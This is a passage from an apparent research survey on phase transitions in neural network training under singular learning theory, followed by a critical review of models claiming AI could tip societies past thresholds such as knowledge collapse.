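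To check this, they drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and classified each sample by its polygon. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. This is good evidence that the switch is real, but the close numerical match deserves some caution because the calculation leaves out the other constant terms, which are poorly understood. The losses in the calculation also omit the factor of ½ that the paper's likelihood puts in front of the squared error. Restoring it moves the predicted switch to about n = 1,317, so the match holds only if the sampled posterior also lacked that factor.

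### What happened in training

The same polygons appeared when Chen and colleagues trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In one set of runs, they started near various 4-gons and trained for 4,500 epochs on 1,000 examples. They chose these starting points to make transitions easier to see, but only a minority of 30 random seeds produced one. In another set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

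The loss plateaued at the values it takes at known critical points. When it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated λ rose sharply. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition, in which a run moves from near one critical point to near another without coming near a third in between. They observed four chains of these transitions. In the table, each plus sign marks an unused feature with a positive bias, and each minus sign marks a corner of the square whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero.

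| Chain of transitions | Features the network represents |
|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1, 2 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 3, 4, 5, 5 |

Every step except the last adds one feature. The last one replaces an output of zero for the sixth feature with its average.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the "dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." If the conjecture holds, then whenever training moves from solution α to solution β, there is some sample size at which β overtakes α in posterior probability. They count this Bayesian phase transition as an antecedent even if a third solution is more probable than both.

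Since training transitions lower the loss, the hypothesis mainly adds that λ should rise. If the loss, λ and the constant all fell in a training transition from α to β, β would have the lower free energy at every sample size. There would then be no Bayesian transition from α to β, and the training transition would be a counterexample.

Chen and colleagues compared free energy curves for all the observed transitions and found likely Bayesian antecedents for every one but two, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. In those two, the estimated λ rises by only 0.2 and 0.1, while the estimates have standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0. The predicted crossings also occur at small n, where the free energy formula is least reliable. If successive training transitions have antecedents at increasing sample sizes, each should reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. The observed transitions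 followed this pattern.

The hypothesis does not claim that every Bayesian transition has a corresponding dynamical one. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is the clearest Bayesian transition in the model, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in training. They suggest that it may be possible but improbable at any given step. A training run can also fail to cross between two solutions because they are far apart or have a high barrier between them, neither of which affects their posterior probabilities.

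### Sample size, training time and single paths

The most obvious objection is that the sample size n did not change while these transitions happened, since every run used a fixed set of 1,000 examples. With Chen and colleagues' values, the free energies of the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon cross only at n ≈ 1,600. At n = 1,000 the 5-gon should still be about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon, yet training moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. This does not refute the hypothesis, which requires only that the free energies cross at some sample size, but it does mean that the posterior for the actual training set did not determine the direction of this step.

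A posterior also covers all regions at once, whereas a training run follows one path. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) states that if one adds random noise and weight decay to gradient flow and waits long enough, the distribution of the weights becomes the posterior. Without noise, a run can stay in a poor local minimum forever, as in the three-layer example. The paper's theory agrees with ordinary training partly because the procedure discards stuck runs.

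Even with noise, the wait can be impractically long. At n = 4,000, most of Chen and colleagues' sampling chains started in the 5⁺-gon region and rarely left it, although the 6-gon has the same λ and a lower loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to find the solutions that Bayesian theory favours, but growing evidence that it does. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes a link between SGD and Bayesian theory for the late stage of training, using an equation for how the distribution of the weights spreads over time. There is still no general theory of the transitions themselves.

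The free energy formula assumes that a solution has the lowest loss in a region around it. A saddle has points of lower loss arbitrarily close by, so the formula does not apply directly to plateaus at the saddles of linear networks. Rising complexity is also weak evidence for a Bayesian explanation specifically, because saddle-to-saddle dynamics produces it in linear networks without involving a posterior.

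λ is hard to measure. The usual estimator starts a noisy sampler at the current weights and records how far the loss rises around them. At very degenerate points, the sampler can move to a solution with lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Some estimates in Chen and colleagues' training plots were negative for this reason. They reran the estimator at the known critical points with smaller steps and discarded chains that had still moved away. The new estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, close to the exact values of 7 and 8.5, but 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon, whose exact value is also 8.5. The estimates are therefore more useful for spotting large jumps than for comparing similar solutions.

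### Later tests

Transformers are a less artificial test. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of input-output pairs. In each sequence, a hidden vector with eight entries, called the task, determined the outputs up to noise, and the network had to infer the task from the earlier pairs. The tasks came from a fixed set of M vectors.

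One good strategy is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line while keeping its coefficients small, which works for any task. The other is to memorise the M tasks and work out which of them fits the sequence, which is more accurate on the training distribution but worse on new tasks. For intermediate M, the transformers first moved towards ridge regression and then towards memorisation, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a changing balance between loss and complexity, in which ridge regression is simpler but memorisation fits better. Their estimates of λ support this account. But the networks' outputs curved towards ridge regression on the way to memorisation, so the results are better evidence for the changing balance than for an abrupt switch.

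Carroll and colleagues report that Hoogland and others had earlier used the same theory to detect the formation of internal structures in small language models, including circuits that continue repeated patterns. Hoogland and others also found transitions in which λ rose during training.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. It replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the network's average reward. Its free energy formula holds for optimal solutions if the task meets a certain condition. For suboptimal solutions, which include the early plateaus, the formula also requires a further condition that one has to check case by case.

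Their experiment used a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random cell otherwise. In the run they describe in most detail, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability early in training. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply, as they had predicted.

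The last stage fits the hypothesis less neatly, because the estimated λ drifted down in every run while the mouse's behaviour and the regret hardly changed. The drift was gradual, so it is not a dynamical transition and does not contradict the hypothesis. But it shows that the weights can keep moving towards simpler solutions during an apparent plateau. If such a move happened abruptly, with no change in regret, a Bayesian antecedent would be hard to find, because the simpler solution would already have the lower free energy at any large sample size.

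These later studies tested whether λ rises when the loss or regret falls. Unlike Chen and colleagues' work on the 5-gon and the 6-gon, they did not sample the posterior to find the matching Bayesian transitions. Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

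## From sudden learning to tipping points in society

Some researchers apply the same mathematics to whole societies and warn that AI could tip them into a worse state. An argument that leads from sudden learning in networks to a social tipping point needs four premises:

1. The abilities of AI systems jump at thresholds.
2. People can see the jumps coming.
3. Societies have thresholds of their own.
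4. AI can push a society across one, and getting back is hard.

AI that improves steadily could still push a society past a tipping point, and a sudden new AI ability could leave a society largely unchanged.

### From a drop in loss to a jump in ability

A test can make smooth progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection in 2023 to reports that large language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. Suppose a model gets each word of an answer right with probability p, and the test accepts a ten-word answer only if every word is right. The score is then p¹⁰, which rises only from 0.1 to 11 percent as p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, but reaches 90 percent at p = 0.99. Scoring each word separately would show steady improvement.

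These reports compared separate models of different sizes, so size is the parameter. A bifurcation would require the solutions that training can reach to change in number or stability at some size, and we can't tell that from a test score. The loss doesn't suggest such a change either. Perrier (2025) notes in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that test loss follows a power law in model size and computing power for many architectures.

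Some sudden gains, though, have an internal cause. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained transformers on an artificial language with a known grammar. Once a network had learned the language's general rules, its performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. They compare this to percolation, in which adding links to a network of points eventually joins many small clusters into a large one. In the simplest random network, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the points when each has fewer than one link on average, but 18 percent of them at an average of 1.1 links and 58 percent at 1.5. When they changed the regularities in the data, their percolation model predicted how the point of sudden improvement would shift, which a scoring artefact would not explain. The experiment doesn't show how many jumps in large models have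 a similar cause.

A pass-or-fail score is sometimes the right measure for society. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent raises the attack's success rate from 35 to 90 percent. The first premise can therefore hold in practice without a bifurcation. Such a jump is fairly easy to predict if someone measures each step separately.

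### Warning signs before a jump

Critical slowing down precedes saddle-node bifurcations as well as pitchforks, so it can be used to predict some other jumps. Rising variance is a second warning sign. If a state returns to equilibrium at rate k while random shocks of strength σ disturb it, its variance is σ²/(2k), which grows as k approaches zero.

Neither sign has to appear before a network escapes from a saddle on a fixed loss, because no stable equilibrium is weakening. The noise-driven jump in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment would also come without them, since the barrier never changed. The absence of these signs is therefore weak evidence that no jump is coming.

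Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes another signal, from a pitchfork bifurcation in a probe. The probe is a small statistical model that fits a mixture of round clusters of equal width to a network's internal activity z, without affecting that activity. The cluster centres are the probe's state, and the parameter is the precision β, defined as 1/width².

When the clusters are wide, all the centres settle at the average activity. Moving them apart in a direction where the activity has variance σ² changes the probe's loss in proportion to 1 − βσ², to leading order. As β grows, this first turns negative in the direction of greatest variance, so the centres separate when β passes

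β_c = 1/λmax(Cov z).

Here λmax(Cov z) is the largest eigenvalue of the activity's covariance matrix, which is the greatest variance in any direction. It is unrelated to the local learning coefficient λ. Crossing β_c means the activity varies more in at least one direction than a single cluster of the probe's current width can describe.

Yang tracked β and β_c during grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and generalises to new ones much later. The networks were one-layer transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. In all 15 runs of the main comparison, β passed β_c between steps 34 and 60, and the networks had typically memorised their examples within about 300 steps. Generalisation took much longer and depended strongly on weight decay. These are the averages for addition modulo 97, with 30 percent of the sums used for training:

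| Weight decay | Steps until generalisation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | none within 50,000 |

The delay is roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because Yang stopped those runs at 50,000 steps, by which point the average run at 0.1 or 0.2 would not have generalised either.

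Yang interprets the crossing as the moment the network becomes able to generalise, and the plateau as a slow escape from a saddle, driven by weight decay. But the saddle in the theory is an arrangement of the probe's cluster centres, and the network's weights need not be near a saddle of the network's loss. Multiplying the activity by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten would also lower β_c a hundredfold without changing the network's output.

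The timing also fits this interpretation poorly. The runs without weight decay crossed as early as the others and ended with a higher ratio of β to β_c than any run that generalised. The runs trained on half of the sums crossed latest, at step 54 on average, but generalised first, after about 1,250 steps. Weight decay clearly matters for grokking in these networks, but the probe isn't needed to show that. Weight decay stayed constant within each run, so no outside parameter crossed a threshold when the network generalised. Noise from random batches did not cause the escape either, because every step used the full training set.

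The ratio may still be useful for monitoring. In one image-processing network whose internal representation gradually collapsed, it gave a warning eight epochs before clustering accuracy fell. Language models are harder to monitor this way. When Yang attached the probe directly to Pythia-160M, a small language model, β was above β_c from the start, so there was no crossing to observe. A crossing did appear in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the model's activity into separate features. After 5 percent of the autoencoder's training, Yang ranked the features by how consistently each responded to one part of speech. By the end of training, the top tenth of that ranking scored 0.82 on this measure and the bottom tenth 0.47, so the early ranking helped predict how consistent the features would become.

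### What a social threshold requires

A small model shows what the third premise involves. Let x be a society's reliance on AI and a the outside pressure to use it, such as competition between firms:

dx/dt = a − 0.5x + x²/(1 + x²).

The middle term makes reliance fade, and the last term makes it reinforce itself. This reinforcement is weak at first, strengthens as reliance grows, and then levels off. The equation is the standard model of phosphorus pollution in a shallow lake with the variables relabelled, and its numbers don't come from data about AI.

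Equilibria satisfy a = 0.5x − x²/(1 + x²). As x grows from 0, the right side rises to about 0.067 at x ≈ 0.30, falls to 0 at x = 1 and then rises again. If the pressure a increases slowly from zero, reliance x rises gradually to about 0.30. At a ≈ 0.067 this low equilibrium vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation, and reliance climbs to about 1.54.

Reducing the pressure slightly does not reverse the change. The high equilibrium persists until a falls to 0, where it meets an unstable one at x = 1, and the slightest further push downwards sends reliance back towards zero. This difference between the tipping point and the return point is called hysteresis. Recovery from small disturbances also slows before the first jump, which gives a warning. A small disturbance shrinks by a factor of e in 2 time units at a = 0, in about 4 at a = 0.05 and in 30 at a = 0.067.

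These results depend on the fading coefficient, which is 0.5 here. At 0.45, the high equilibrium remains stable even when the outside pressure is zero. At 0.6, the society tips at a ≈ 0.102 and returns at 0.090, so there is little hysteresis. Above about 0.65 there is no threshold, and reliance rises smoothly with pressure. Establishing a tipping point would therefore require evidence that reliance on AI reinforces itself and that this reinforcement is strong enough relative to the forces that reduce reliance.

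Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*. They require a tipping point to have self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence, and call a change that lacks any of these an "important transition". The feedback must be strong enough that one unit of change causes at least one more. They also apply the concept to societies. Electric cars are one example, because early buyers encourage charging stations, better models and lower prices. They warn that a threshold is usually a surface in a space of several parameters. The Amazon rainforest's threshold, for instance, depends on at least temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation.

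Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*, doubt that the lake picture fits most social change. Single control parameters are hard to identify in societies, which often do not settle into a new stable state because their institutions, norms and technologies keep evolving. Smith and colleagues prefer to ask how likely a society is to change course, and use "path bifurcation" for a split between possible futures even where no alternative equilibria exist. Lenton, Milkoreit and Wunderling co-authored both papers, so the two sides of the dispute overlap.

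The broader definition is probably more realistic, but it makes the mathematics much less useful. Without equilibria or an identifiable parameter, the saddle-node bifurcation no longer predicts hysteresis or slow recovery, so anyone who expects them needs separate evidence. Some writers use "bifurcation" even more loosely. *AI and the Rise of Societal Bifurcation* (2026) uses "societal bifurcation" to mean a growing divide between a minority who use AI reflectively and a majority who depend on it. The paper has no dynamical model or testable hypotheses.

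### Can AI push a society across?

The clearest formal case for the fourth premise comes from economics. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), the state is a community's stock of general knowledge, X, and the parameter is the accuracy of AI advice on individual cases. People's effort on their own problems also adds a little to X. Accurate advice gives them less reason to make that effort, while X loses value over time because the world changes.

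Whether there is a threshold depends on ε, the elasticity of effort. If the reward for effort halves, effort falls by a factor of 2^ε. When X is small, the reward is proportional to √X, so people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). Keeping X constant requires effort proportional to X². For ε above 4, a community with little knowledge therefore makes too little effort to maintain it, and X falls to zero. Zero knowledge is then a stable state. A stable high-knowledge state can also exist, with an unstable state between the two. As AI accuracy increases, the unstable and high-knowledge states move toward each other and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation, after which X falls to zero from any starting point.

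Recovery is harder than in the lake model because zero knowledge remains stable however inaccurate the AI is. A summary from the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. But in the model, an unstable state exists even without AI, so a moratorium works only if it starts before knowledge falls below that level.

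An elasticity of 4 is a strong assumption, because it means halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth. Below 4, more accurate AI still erodes knowledge, but the stock shrinks smoothly and recovers from any positive level if the AI becomes less accurate. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how sharply people reduce their effort. The best evidence Kallel and El Louadi cite is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and internal wikis, and a decline on one site can't show that there are two stable states.

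The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI does contribute some, the main results hold as long as AI can't fully replace human effort, but some knowledge remains in the collapsed state. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change which states are stable.

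Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, find a similar bifurcation in a model of individual thinking. Its slow variables are reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, which support each other, and AI can strengthen or weaken that support. If AI sufficiently weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, increasing the AI's capacity eventually removes the stable state. Recovery slows as this threshold approaches, at nearly the square-root rate that theory predicts. Under other settings, both reasoning and knowledge improve. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strengths of AI's effects instead of fitting them to data, so the model shows that a threshold is possible but not where it would be. They also caution that slow recovery is not yet a practical warning signal, because the model leaves out random fluctuations and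 differences between people.

### From thresholds to damage

Perrier tries to connect thresholds with heavy-tailed damage, in which extreme losses are far more likely than under a normal distribution. Damage is zero until a random parameter α passes a threshold α_c. The main theorem equates the probability of damage greater than y with the probability that α exceeds α_c + η(y), where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. But if damage is always finite, the two probabilities can't be equal for large y, because the first approaches zero while the second approaches the probability of crossing the threshold, which is positive.

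The proof assumes that the system's jump becomes infinitely large as α approaches α_c from above. But in Perrier's example of a fold, the jump grows like √(α − α_c), so it is smallest at the threshold. If damage is the square of the jump, extreme damage requires α to be far beyond α_c, and a normally distributed α would not produce a heavy tail. If there is no damage below the threshold, the probability of any damage still cannot exceed the probability of crossing it. Using even this bound requires knowing what α is, which Perrier leaves open. Candidates include computing power and the intensity of attacks.

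*Silicon Boundaries*, a project at Oxford, makes broader claims. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group announced it in a press release, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026). The accompanying report, Thomä and Caldecott's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026), defines a boundary as the point where AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Such a boundary need not be a bifurcation, because harms can overtake benefits gradually. For example, if using an amount x of AI brings benefits of 2x and harms of x², the two are equal at x = 2, where both curves are smooth. Thomä and Caldecott do argue, though, that crossing a boundary can trigger irreversible change.

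The report proposes these thresholds but does not measure them. A diagram gives 1.5°C as the boundary for global warming but has question marks for AI. Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the science is unsettled, but argue that the boundaries may still exist. That is true, and it is a reason to look for them, but it isn't evidence that they exist. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's project page now lists 45 boundaries, and the group is still working out thresholds for them. It expects the thresholds to vary between societies and to move as regulation, education and institutions change.

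### Harm without a threshold

Serious harm may happen without a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces the human work on which these institutions depend. The loss could become irreversible because people would no longer have enough influence to undo it.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a related danger, in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. Such interactions can greatly increase harm without creating a tipping point. If each unit of harm causes another 0.8 units, which cause 0.64 more, and so on, the total is five times the original harm. The harm becomes self-propelling, as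 Abrams and colleagues require of a tipping point, only when each unit causes at least one more. Below that level, halving the original harm halves the total, so even partial measures help.
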